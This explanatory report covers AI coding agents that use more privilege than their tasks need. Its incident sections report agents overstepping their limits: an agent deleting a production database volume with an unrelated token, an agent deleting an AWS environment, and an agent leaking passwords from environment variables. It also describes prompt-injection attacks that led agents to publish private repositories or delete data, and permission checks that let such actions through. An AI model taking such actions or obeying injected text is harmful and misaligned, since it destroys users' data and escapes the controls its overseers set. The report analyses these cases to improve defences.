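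In the original study, the most common types of excess for most models were using administrator rights and skipping safety checks. For nine of the eleven models, the least common type was using a tool that affects more users or systems than the task requires. Agents more typically failed by finishing the assigned task in a way that avoided the usual controls, which gives little support to the idea that they explore everything they can reach.

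### What training and instructions change

Yang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop models from using tools with more privilege than a legitimate task needs. They tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behavior, the first model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the second's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

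They then trained models to use less privilege, first on about 2,000 worked examples and then on new tasks with a reward. Finishing with ordinary tools alone earned 1 point, using a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones earned 0.3, and using one too early lost 1 point. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little. The training tasks were new, but they used the same pattern of one error followed by success, so part of the improvement may come from learning that a second attempt works.

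Instructions also reduced the unnecessary use of powerful tools. In the rerun, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool it didn't need at some point in 77.2% of tasks. Labels showing how powerful each tool was lowered this only to 73.0%, because the model mostly tried more ordinary tools first and then turned to a powerful one. An instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level lowered it to 53.5%, and the instruction and labels together lowered it to 39.3%.

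These results come from simulations in which the researchers gave the agent the powerful tools directly. On a laptop, the agent would usually have to find a credential first, which may make overreach less common. Neither study included the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released by August 2026. Similar choices also occur in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the action.

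### PocketOS and the token for web domains

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, citing PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at the cloud provider Railway.

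A coding agent deleted a production database using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent needed only one request to delete the volume that held the database, and the incident took nine seconds.

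The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Its customers had trouble working without their recent data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware, so early accounts of permanent loss are out of date.

Crane says Railway gave no warning that a token made for domains could delete volumes. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

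When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it after the event. The token, the request and the deletion are better established, because Railway confirmed them.

Of the incidents described here, this is the clearest case of an agent using access that its task didn't call for. The task concerned staging, but the agent used a token meant for domains to make a deletion in production. As in many ToolPrivBench runs, it met an obstacle and then turned to a more powerful method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation, had the lowest rate in that benchmark, so a good average doesn't rule out a disastrous individual case. If the token had been limited to domains, the same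 mistake would have produced only an error message.

### Kiro and the argument over user error

The facts of the AWS case are less certain. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the AI work "without intervention".

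Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It called the report of a second event entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

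A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". The reference was deleted before a staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

If the Financial Times account is right, the December outage happened because an agent chose to delete the environment and the role it was using allowed it to. The outage would not have happened without either one, so the dispute over blame is largely about which to change.

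If Amazon is right, the company should correct the role and check who can change production. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access, which also protects against careless engineers. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production anyway. If the employees are right, an agent shouldn't make destructive changes alone, even if its engineer is allowed to. Either someone would have to approve such changes, or the agent would need less authority than the engineer.

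Amazon is right that any tool using that role could have caused the same outage, but neither side has offered evidence on whether an engineer would have been as likely to delete the environment. Amazon had a reason to blame the role, because it sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it weekly. Its unnamed critics may have had their own motives.

Even Amazon's version supports the concern about inherited access. An engineer had more access than the company expected, and that extra access led to damage when an agent acted under the engineer's role. But Kiro is a less clear example of overreach than PocketOS, because the engineers had asked it to change something in that system. Kiro probably overreached in the operation it chose rather than in the system it changed.

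### Error, persistence and hostile text

These incidents have different causes, which call for different remedies. One cause is error, where the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Clearer names and a way to undo deletions help with errors like this.

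Another cause is excessive persistence. The agent may understand the task but go further than the user would approve to finish it. AI companies have reported agents that search for other credentials after a login fails. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. An agent that stops and reports the missing file avoids this but leaves more tasks unfinished.

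The third cause is hostile text, or prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues, in their earlier paper on elastic least privilege, cite a case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker planted code in Amazon's Q Developer assistant that ordered it to delete data from customers' computers. AWS traced that attack to a GitHub token whose scope was too broad, so excess access helped the attacker before any agent had read the instructions.

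Models differ greatly in how easily such text misleads them. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios, ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks. The test left out both companies' browser safeguards, so the gap could be different in ordinary use.

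The programmer Simon Willison worries more about hostile text than about accidents, and inherited access is a good reason to agree. An agent that makes a mistake or tries too hard usually stays fairly close to its task. It is more likely to use a token in the same project than to explore the payroll system, but an attacker may want the payroll system. Oso's picture of an agent that goes through everything it can reach is most realistic in an attack, because the attacker has a motive to use permissions that the developer never used.

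### Are people more restrained?

Neither ToolPrivBench study tested people, so the results can't show that agents overreach more than developers do. A developer who sees the same tool fail twice might also use an administrator's override. Sinclair and Smith describe people getting around restrictions at work by borrowing passwords and using unapproved tools.

There are still reasons to expect agents to behave differently from people. Parkinson and colleagues note that agents don't fear audits, so a rule that deters people because they might get caught may not deter an agent. Abdelwahab argues that people know production and staging mean different things even when an interface treats them alike, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Abdelwahab's account is based on one company's experience and was given after an embarrassing incident,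 but it fits what happened at PocketOS.

An agent's speed adds risk even if its judgment is as good as a developer's. A developer who has to find a token, look up the right command and type it has several chances to reconsider. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to have stopped it. But Claude was willing to leave most of the benchmark tasks unfinished, which suggests that some agents may be more cautious than a developer with a deadline.

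### How often does it happen?

Public incidents can't show how often agents use access that their task did not call for. The PocketOS incident became known because the company's founder wrote a post about losing a database, and the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. An agent that reads a file it didn't need, or quietly uses an old key to finish a job, rarely makes the news. Public cases are therefore probably more serious than the typical case and only a small fraction of all cases.

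Surveys don't provide a rate either. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations, but it counts an organization the same whether this happened once or every day. Zenity, a security company that sells controls for AI agents, commissioned the survey.

The 53% is consistent with very different rates of violation per session. If every organization had run 26,000 agent sessions, each with the same risk, a risk of about one in 34,000 would be enough for 53% of organizations to have had at least one violation. If each had run only 260 sessions, the risk would have to be about one in 340.

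Anthropic has published percentages from real sessions, but they don't measure how often agents use access that their task did not call for. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged, so these percentages don't give a rate for all sessions, and a harmful action need not involve excess access.

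There appears to be no public figure for how often coding agents use permissions their task does not require, measured across all sessions or hours of agent work, including uneventful ones. Without one, we can't tell whether a typical developer encounters this overreach every week or never.

A company can decide whether to restrict a token like the one at PocketOS without knowing how often agents misuse access, since limiting that token to domains would have taken almost no effort. The rate matters more when removing access could disrupt work, as with a production database that an on-call developer may need. For now, companies can only guess at the rate in such cases.

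## Does an agent's authority grow over time?

An agent's authority can grow when the developer gains more access, which expands what the agent can reach. It can also grow when someone loosens the agent's settings, which mostly lets the agent do more without asking.

People's access tends to accumulate because few complain about having too much. A developer who joins the on-call rota in March may get a role in the production account, and an agent on that laptop can then use the role too, even though nobody has changed the agent's settings. Parkinson and colleagues note that the identities and roles beneath agents change slowly and that organisations review them "periodically, if at all". The agent loses this access when the company revokes the developer's role.

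An agent's authority can grow when developers save approvals, add MCP servers or copy configuration files. Anthropic lets a team keep a project's `.mcp.json` file in its repository, so a server that one developer adds can reach colleagues along with the code. The access it adds depends on its credential. A server that uses each developer's own login may add little, but one with a shared database key may give the agent access to the whole database.

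The two kinds of growth can combine. Suppose a developer lets the agent run every command that begins with `aws s3` while the laptop has access only to a test account. A year later, the developer gets a production role and makes it the default. The agent can now delete production files without asking, because the rule matches only the text of a command, not the account it runs in.

### How one answer becomes a lasting rule

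When an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode tries to run `npm test`, the developer sees the command and several possible answers. "Yes" runs it once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" also saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, usually at the root of the repository. According to Anthropic, the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, including subdirectories and extra working copies. The agent can then run `npm test` with any options without a prompt until somebody removes the rule.

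If the agent joins commands together, one answer can make Claude Code save up to five rules, one for each part that needs approval.

A saved rule can also come to allow more than it did at first. A rule that allows `npm test` allows whatever script the project's `package.json` file defines as its test, so an agent that can edit that file can change what the rule permits.

Claude Code limits this growth. Permission to edit files ends with the session, and the "don't ask again" option appears only when the prompt can show everything that option would allow. Claude Code also ignores some very broad allow rules, such as one that allows every tool. A deny rule overrides any saved approval. Developers can list and delete their rules with the `/permissions` command, but the approval doesn't require them to review it later.

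### Five new rules a week

A small model shows why removal matters. Suppose a developer has *n* rules, adds *a* new ones each week and removes a share *r* of the existing ones. The following week the developer has

(1 − *r*) × *n* + *a*

rules. The number stops changing when removals equal additions, which happens at *n* = *a*/*r*. The table starts from zero and assumes five new rules a week. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real developers.

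| Share removed each week | After 17 weeks | After 52 weeks | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 260 | No limit |
| 1% | 79 | 204 | 500 |
| 10% | 42 | 50 | 50 |

After four months, a list that will level off at 500 entries looks almost the same as one that will grow forever, so a single snapshot of young configuration files can't show whether their lists will level off.

The model assumes that rules are added at a constant rate, but each saved rule also prevents some future prompts. A real list may level off even if nobody removes anything, because the agent has little left to ask about. The number of rules is also a poor measure of authority. One rule that allows any Python command gives the agent more freedom than 200 rules for particular tests.

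### How readily people approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions instead of the user. The company's August 2026 announcement gives a figure of 97%. Neither percentage measures growth in the agent's authority, because a plain "Yes" saves no rule and most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The increase also doesn't establish that users became less careful, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same users or the same kinds of prompt.

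The data on settings files are more relevant. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had nearly as broad rules, allowing programs such as Python. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

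This is the best available evidence that settings are becoming looser across Claude Code's users, but it doesn't show how any one user's settings change. The share would rise if more people wrote a first rule and never added another. It could also rise if cautious users stopped using the product.

People may also approve more as a session goes on. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent could therefore get more commands approved with no change to its settings. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the result to argue for auto mode.

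### Passwords inside saved approvals

Saved approvals can also contain credentials. If an agent puts a database password in a command and the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code can save the whole command, including the password. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that the security company Apiiro reproduced this with recent models and that, of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved full commands in approvals by default.

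In November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, gives the detailed results:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Saved-approval files found | 104,185 |
| Files containing at least one secret | 1,122 (1.1%) |
| Different secrets in those files | 1,379 |
| Different secrets after adding file histories, shared settings and agent transcripts | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

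The often-quoted total of 2,539 secrets therefore covers more than current saved approvals. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the approval files, but 1,122 is the number of files. Its figure of 1,160 secrets from the other places fits Reed's numbers, since adding the 1,379 secrets in the approval files gives 2,539.

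More than a third of the secrets open a database directly. Apiiro counted a secret as real if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either had a known provider's format or was a password next to a public host name. Apiiro didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key did.

An earlier search found a higher rate in software packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the approval file in 428. Of those files, 33, or about one in 13, contained what the article calls live credentials. The two searches covered different groups of developers and may have counted secrets differently, so the gap doesn't mean the problem became rarer between April and November.

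Saving a password this way can make the agent's access last longer, though it doesn't add any new access at first because the agent already had the password when it wrote the command. If the developer later moves the password into a password manager but doesn't change it, the copy in the project directory still works. Like a `.env` file, the copy also remains readable in any sandbox that includes the project. Once the file is in a public repository, strangers and their agents can use the password too.

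Apiiro also found that one in ten approval files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Cornelißen takes this as a sign that secrets build up as a developer keeps using Claude Code. That is plausible, but a larger file has more places for a secret, and size is only a rough guide to age, since a developer could have created a large file in one afternoon.

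### Configuration files that nobody revises

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined configuration files for coding agents in public GitHub repositories in June 2026. Developers had never revised 58% of the 6,145 files after first committing them, compared with 14% of GitHub's build-pipeline workflows.

Part of this difference comes from age, since the median agent file was four months old and the median workflow was 17 months old. The gap is narrower when measured per month, with a median of 0.4 commits for agent files and 0.6 for workflows.

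The 58% shows that developers rarely remove anything from these files, which would matter if the files granted too much to begin with. It isn't evidence that settings grow, because a file that nobody has revised hasn't gained any rules. The study also misses much of the growth from saved approvals because, as UpGuard points out, developers usually leave their local settings files out of the repository.

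Fewer than 1% of the agent files declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the workflows. Madatha warns that this result is only indicative, because agent files have no standard way to declare permissions and the parser that searched for them was unreliable. Six of its 37 matches were wrong. But even if the parser had missed nine out of ten declarations, the true share would be only about 5%.

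The difference in file types is a bigger problem for the comparison than the parser. Every workflow file can contain a permissions field, but many of the agent files were probably plain instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which can't set permissions. A missing declaration also doesn't mean that the agent can do anything, because the product's default limits still apply.

Copying could spread loose settings from one project to another. Madatha found that about 10% of configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after adjusting for forks (copies of whole repositories), and presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread between projects. However, only 6,145 of the 30,581 files counted are agent files. The other four-fifths are workflows that have nothing to do with agents, so the share of duplicates among agent files alone could be much higher or lower.

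### Access that returned with an editor

An agent's authority can also change within a day, even when its rules and role stay the same. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that ran all day on a Raspberry Pi. Huang had limited its GitHub token to the repository it needed and had turned off SSH key forwarding to that machine.

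Huang also worked on the Pi remotely through the editor Visual Studio Code. While the editor was disconnected, Huang asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository from GitHub in a terminal session that had started during an earlier connection. The attempt failed because Git looked for the editor's local socket, through which it could have obtained Huang's GitHub login, and found nothing there.

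Later, Huang reconnected the editor to debug other code and repeated the request. This time the agent copied the private repository. The connection had restored the socket, which any program running under Huang's account could use. Huang attributes the access to being logged in to GitHub Copilot in the editor, and suggests signing out of Copilot on such machines or running the agent on a separate one.

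The agent has the extra access only while the editor is connected, so its authority doesn't increase permanently. But the copied repository stays on the Pi afterward. An agent that runs all day is also running during every such connection, so a malicious instruction that fails at night may succeed when the developer starts work. Huang told the agent to try, so the case doesn't show that agents look for this access on their own.

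### Changes in the other direction

Some defaults have become stricter. Since August 2026, Claude Code has started new sessions in auto mode on several plans, unless the developer has chosen another default. In auto mode, it ignores saved rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, but keeps narrow ones. The broad rules stay in the settings file, and Anthropic says they apply again when the developer switches to another mode.

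Whether auto mode reduces an agent's authority depends on what the developer did before. It adds a check for a developer who had allowed all Python commands, but it lets the agent do more without a person's consent if the developer used to read every prompt carefully. Anthropic concedes that the second case is "arguably a regression". By default, auto mode's classifier should also block the agent from changing its own permission settings.

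A classifier can also apply an earlier approval too broadly. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the actions in a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. One of its mistakes was to treat approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent for a new one.

According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026), the head of Claude Code said in November that Anthropic was considering a way to remove passwords and other secrets from saved approvals.

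Limits can become more common once a product makes them easy to set, as seems to have happened with build pipelines. Koishybayev and colleagues' 2022 study found a permissions field in 0.2% of GitHub workflows, and Madatha's study four years later found one in 33%. The two studies chose repositories differently, which may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

### What would show drift

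Least-privilege drift is a widening gap between the permissions an agent holds and those it needs. To show it, researchers would have to measure the agent's effective authority and record its saved rules in the same workspaces repeatedly, for example every month for a year. They would also have to check what the agent needs each time, because a growing project may legitimately require more access. One way is to keep the task fixed. If fixing the same failing test takes two permissions in January and two in December, but the agent's total has risen from 150 to 300, the gap has widened.

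Huang's case shows that the time of each measurement also matters. A check at midnight would have missed the access that came with the editor, so researchers would have to measure access several times a day or record it continuously.

None of the studies described here tracked permissions in the same workspaces over time. UpGuard apparently counted the permissions in public settings files only once. Madatha counted how often files changed but not how many changes added or removed permissions. Anthropic's trend covers its users as a group.

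Researchers could get part of the answer from existing data. When a developer has committed a settings file several times, its Git history contains the earlier versions, and a program could count the rules in each. But people who publish their local settings may be less careful than most, and the history would not show what their credentials gave access to at the time. Anthropic already collects data on settings files, so it could avoid the first problem by reporting how individual users' rules change from month to month. It would still need the developers' employers to say what those rules let the agent reach.

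## Do periodic access reviews work for people, and would they work for agents?

Many companies use access reviews to find permissions their employees don't need. Managers or system owners go through a list of who can do what and confirm or revoke each item. The list usually comes from company systems, so it leaves out the key files on a laptop and a coding agent's saved rules. But a review can change what a developer is allowed to do, and the developer's agents inherit the change.

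### A review, step by step

Suppose a developer moves from the payments team to the search team in February, and the next quarterly review starts in April. Someone first exports each application's entitlements, the records of which permissions each account holds, and matches the accounts to the staff list. One line may show that this developer can still write to the payments repository. The company assigns each line to a reviewer, often the person's manager or the application's owner, who marks it "keep" or "revoke".

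An administrator or the review software then removes whatever the reviewers revoked. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a product in which reviewers can revoke a person's access to an application, particular entitlements inside it, or the groups that grant it. They can also restore access while the review is open, which makes a mistaken removal less harmful. Finally, the company keeps a record of the decisions and removals for its auditors.

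Each step can fail separately. If the export leaves out an application, nobody reviews access to it. The search team's manager may not know whether the developer still helps the payments team. If a decision to revoke access only opens a ticket for another department, the developer keeps the access until somebody there handles the ticket. The records can be complete even when many of the decisions were wrong.

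### What the rules require

Two widely used sets of rules call for periodic access reviews. PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, and its wording below comes from the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025). NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls, which many private companies also use.

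| Rule | What it covers | How often | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts, including those of outside vendors | At least every six months | Check that access still fits the person's job, deal with any that doesn't, and have management acknowledge the result |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | As often as the organisation's own risk analysis says | The same, judged by the function the account performs |
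| NIST AC-2 | Accounts | The organisation decides | Check that accounts comply with its rules for managing them |
| NIST AC-6(7) | Privileges of the users it selects | The organisation decides | Check that the need still exists, and reassign or remove privileges if necessary |

Both PCI requirements became mandatory after 31 March 2025. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) reports that version 4.0.1 still applied in mid-2026, when the council asked for comments on it.

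NIST's *Review of User Privileges* explains that the need for a privilege can change along with an organisation's work, its technology or the threats it faces. Some changes shouldn't wait for a review, though. AC-2, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires organisations to notify account managers, within a deadline the organisation sets, when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs access. A version for US criminal justice data, listed by myctrl.tools, sets that deadline at one day but requires a review only once a year. PCI requires organisations to revoke leavers' access immediately and to disable or remove inactive accounts within 90 days. The periodic review is therefore mainly a way to catch changes that nobody reported.

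None of these rules sets a standard for how accurate reviewers' decisions must be. For 7.2.4, PCI expects assessors to examine policies and documented results and to interview staff. An assessor can use this evidence to establish that a review took place, but would find it much harder to tell whether the reviewers were right.

### One company's 71,464 decisions

*Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) includes a 2021 study, written with Groll and others, of a quarterly access review at a large European telecommunications company. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions about the access of 10,891 employees, or about 84 decisions per reviewer. The reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided, for reasons such as illness and technical problems.

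The researchers expected most of the permissions to be correct, and earlier reviews had probably removed some of the incorrect ones, so a revocation rate of 1.2% doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

In the long run, careful and careless reviewers can have the same revocation rate. Suppose that 1.2% of a company's permissions become unneeded each quarter. Reviewers who catch all of them revoke 1.2% per quarter. Reviewers who catch only 5% of unneeded permissions each quarter let a backlog build up until it reaches 24% of all permissions. They then also revoke 1.2% per quarter, because 5% of 24% is 1.2%.

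Telling the two apart requires a separate estimate of how many permissions are excessive. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten access management specialists, who estimated on average that 22.8% of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations are excessive. (This is far below the 83% of permissions that active workers left unused in Oso's study, probably in part because people need some of the access they rarely use.) If the 22.8% estimate holds for the telecommunications company, its reviewers caught about one unneeded permission in twenty. That figure is rough because it combines ten people's guesses about companies in general with the results of a single review.

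The researchers also found individual mistakes by training a model on each reviewer's decisions and having the models vote on other reviewers' decisions. Models with experience of similar cases got more weight. In one large application, the method flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals as suspicious, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 were errors. The researchers had set the method to flag only a few cases, so 30 is a minimum and a poor guide to the total number of errors.

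Four of the errors concerned two employees who had left the company the previous month. Their manager knew they had left and marked their access for removal. A system administrator didn't know, and approved the permissions that the manager had not been asked about.

### What reviewers can do with better information

People can do much better when they know what each permission is for. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them unneeded. On average, the students took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per permission, and 21.6% of the permissions they kept were unneeded. These averages imply that they removed about three-quarters of the unneeded permissions and a little over a tenth of the needed ones.

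The gap between three in four and one in twenty probably comes more from information than from ability. The students had a description that told them enough to decide every case, whereas a real manager may have to ask several people about a single permission. The experiment was also easier because half of the permissions were wrong, which gave the students good reason to look for errors, and because nobody would lose a day's work if the students removed too many.

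### Habit, names and missing data

For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about access reviews and identified several difficulties, including the number of permissions, their technical complexity and the frequency of reviews. Baumer's specialists confirmed these difficulties ten years later.

These difficulties encourage reviewers to approve access out of habit, and so do colleagues who complain only when access is missing. Some reluctance to revoke access remains even when reviewers have no colleagues to annoy, since the students kept 56.1% of the permissions when only 50% were correct.

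Baumer and colleagues tried to counter this by preselecting "revoke" for one group of students. The group kept only 51.8% of the permissions, but its decisions were no more accurate. Unneeded permissions made up 22.9% of what it kept, compared with 21.0% in a group with no preselected answers. Preselected answers saved time, but they also make it easier to stop thinking, and two participants appear to have accepted the default for all 160 permissions.

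Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions doesn't guarantee that they think about them either. One specialist's company asked reviewers to write a note for each permission, and one reviewer entered question marks every time. Another specialist described colleagues who filter the reminder emails into a folder they never open.

The 93.9% approval rate is close to that of Claude Code users, who accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most items were probably legitimate in both cases, and a long run of legitimate items makes an illegitimate one easy to miss.

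Unreadable names add to the problem. A manager who sees an entitlement called `FIN_GL_RW_02` may have to guess what it allows, and keeping it is the safer choice. The analyst firm KuppingerCole recommends uniform names and understandable descriptions so that reviewers can make informed decisions instead of "rubber stamping". Even a readable name can leave the extent of the access unclear. The AWS policy `PowerUserAccess`, for example, grants full access to nearly every AWS service.

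Reviewers may also lack usage data. If the list shows only what the developer can do, the manager can't see that the developer last wrote to the payments repository in February. A last-used date would show the manager which permissions to ask about, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer still needs the access, because emergency access also goes unused for long periods. Jaferian and colleagues concluded that reviewers also need to know about the person's job and the history of the access policy.

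They designed an interface called AuthzMap to supply such context and tested it against two commercial products with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. This result and the experiment on preselected answers suggest that better review software saves time more reliably than it improves decisions.

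### How long an unneeded permission survives

Suppose that reviews take place every *T* days and that a reviewer removes an unneeded permission with probability *p*. If the permission is equally likely to become unneeded on any day between two reviews, the wait for the next review is *T*/2 days on average. Reviewers then miss the permission (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before one of them removes it, and each miss adds *T* days. The average survival time in days is therefore

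*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The table gives the result for quarterly reviews (*T* = 90) and for PCI's six-monthly minimum (*T* = 182).

| Chance of removal at each review | Quarterly | Every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 days | 91 days |
| 0.75 | 75 days | 152 days |
| 0.5 | 135 days | 273 days |
| 0.1 | 855 days | 1,729 days |
| 0.05 | 1,755 days | 3,549 days |

The students' performance corresponds to a chance of roughly 0.75 that a review removes an unneeded permission, and the estimate for the telecommunications company corresponds to a chance of roughly 0.05. At that company, an unneeded permission would survive quarterly reviews for nearly five years on average.

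Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each review is independent of the earlier ones. A manager who didn't recognise a permission in January probably won't recognise it in April. Suppose half of the unneeded permissions are obvious, with a 0.9 chance of removal at each review, and the other half are obscure, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance is 0.5, but the average survival time under quarterly reviews rises from 135 days to (55 + 855)/2 = 455 days.

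More frequent reviews help only if reviewers stay attentive. Suppose a company's reviewers catch half of the unneeded permissions in each quarterly review. Switching to monthly reviews shortens the average time an unneeded permission lasts only if reviewers still catch more than 20% of them each time. Baumer and colleagues note that organisations may not finish one review before the next begins, so tripling the workload could easily make the decisions worse. For most companies, giving reviewers better information is probably safer than adding reviews.

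All of these periods are much longer than an agent's session. A 20-minute session would fit into 135 days 9,720 times. Even with perfect quarterly reviews, an unneeded permission would last 45 days on average. In that time, a developer who starts ten sessions each working day would run about 320. Perfect reviews would have to take place every 40 minutes to reduce an unneeded permission's average duration to 20 minutes.

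### What carries over to agents

Several parts of a review would still be useful for agents, starting with the inventory. The telecommunications company built its inventory from staff records and 13 applications. An inventory for a coding agent would also need to include the credentials, live sessions and MCP servers on the developer's machine, which a central export doesn't show.

It also helps to have a named owner who can explain what each credential is for. For credentials on a laptop, that is naturally the developer. An agent in a build pipeline has no natural owner, so the company has to appoint one and replace them when they leave. Veza points out that machine identities typically persist until somebody removes them, because they don't go through HR's offboarding process.

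Removing unused access would also work for agents. If neither the developer nor any agent has used a key for 90 days, daily work can't depend on it. But PCI's inactivity rule is too coarse for this because it applies to whole accounts. If a developer logs in every morning, the rule would leave an old payments permission in place.

A review after a job change helps immediately. If the company removes the developer's payments access in February, the developer's agents lose it at the same time. KuppingerCole describes reviews triggered by events such as job changes and reorganisations, in addition to periodic ones. Events specific to agents could also trigger a review, such as adding an MCP server or ending a project.

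### What carries over badly

Reviews on a fixed schedule suit access whose purpose changes over months, but an agent's needs change with every task. If an agent receives a permission for 20 minutes at a random time, the chance that a quarterly export includes it is about 1 in 6,500. The export would include the agent's standing credentials, but the agent may have done hundreds of different tasks since the last review, so the reviewer has no single job to compare them with.

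Reviews also work best when each account belongs to one person with one job. Parkinson and colleagues explain that an agent may act on a user's behalf or have its own identity. An agent that acts on the developer's behalf has no entry of its own in the review. An agent with its own account does, but a company may use that account for many unrelated tasks. A reviewer asked whether an account called `coding-agent` needs write access to 50 repositories may correctly answer yes, because each repository comes up in some task, even though no single task needs more than one or two.

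Reviewing line by line has a further weakness, which Parisel describes: it can miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

Past use is a poorer guide to future need for an agent than for a person. A salesperson who edited customer records last quarter will probably do so again next quarter, but a coding agent may fix a test today and change a database's structure tomorrow. The record of past use may also include the behavior that a review should prevent. A usage report on the PocketOS token would have shown that an agent had used it to delete a storage volume, so a reviewer who keeps every permission that has been used would keep the permission to delete volumes.

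### When the log names the developer

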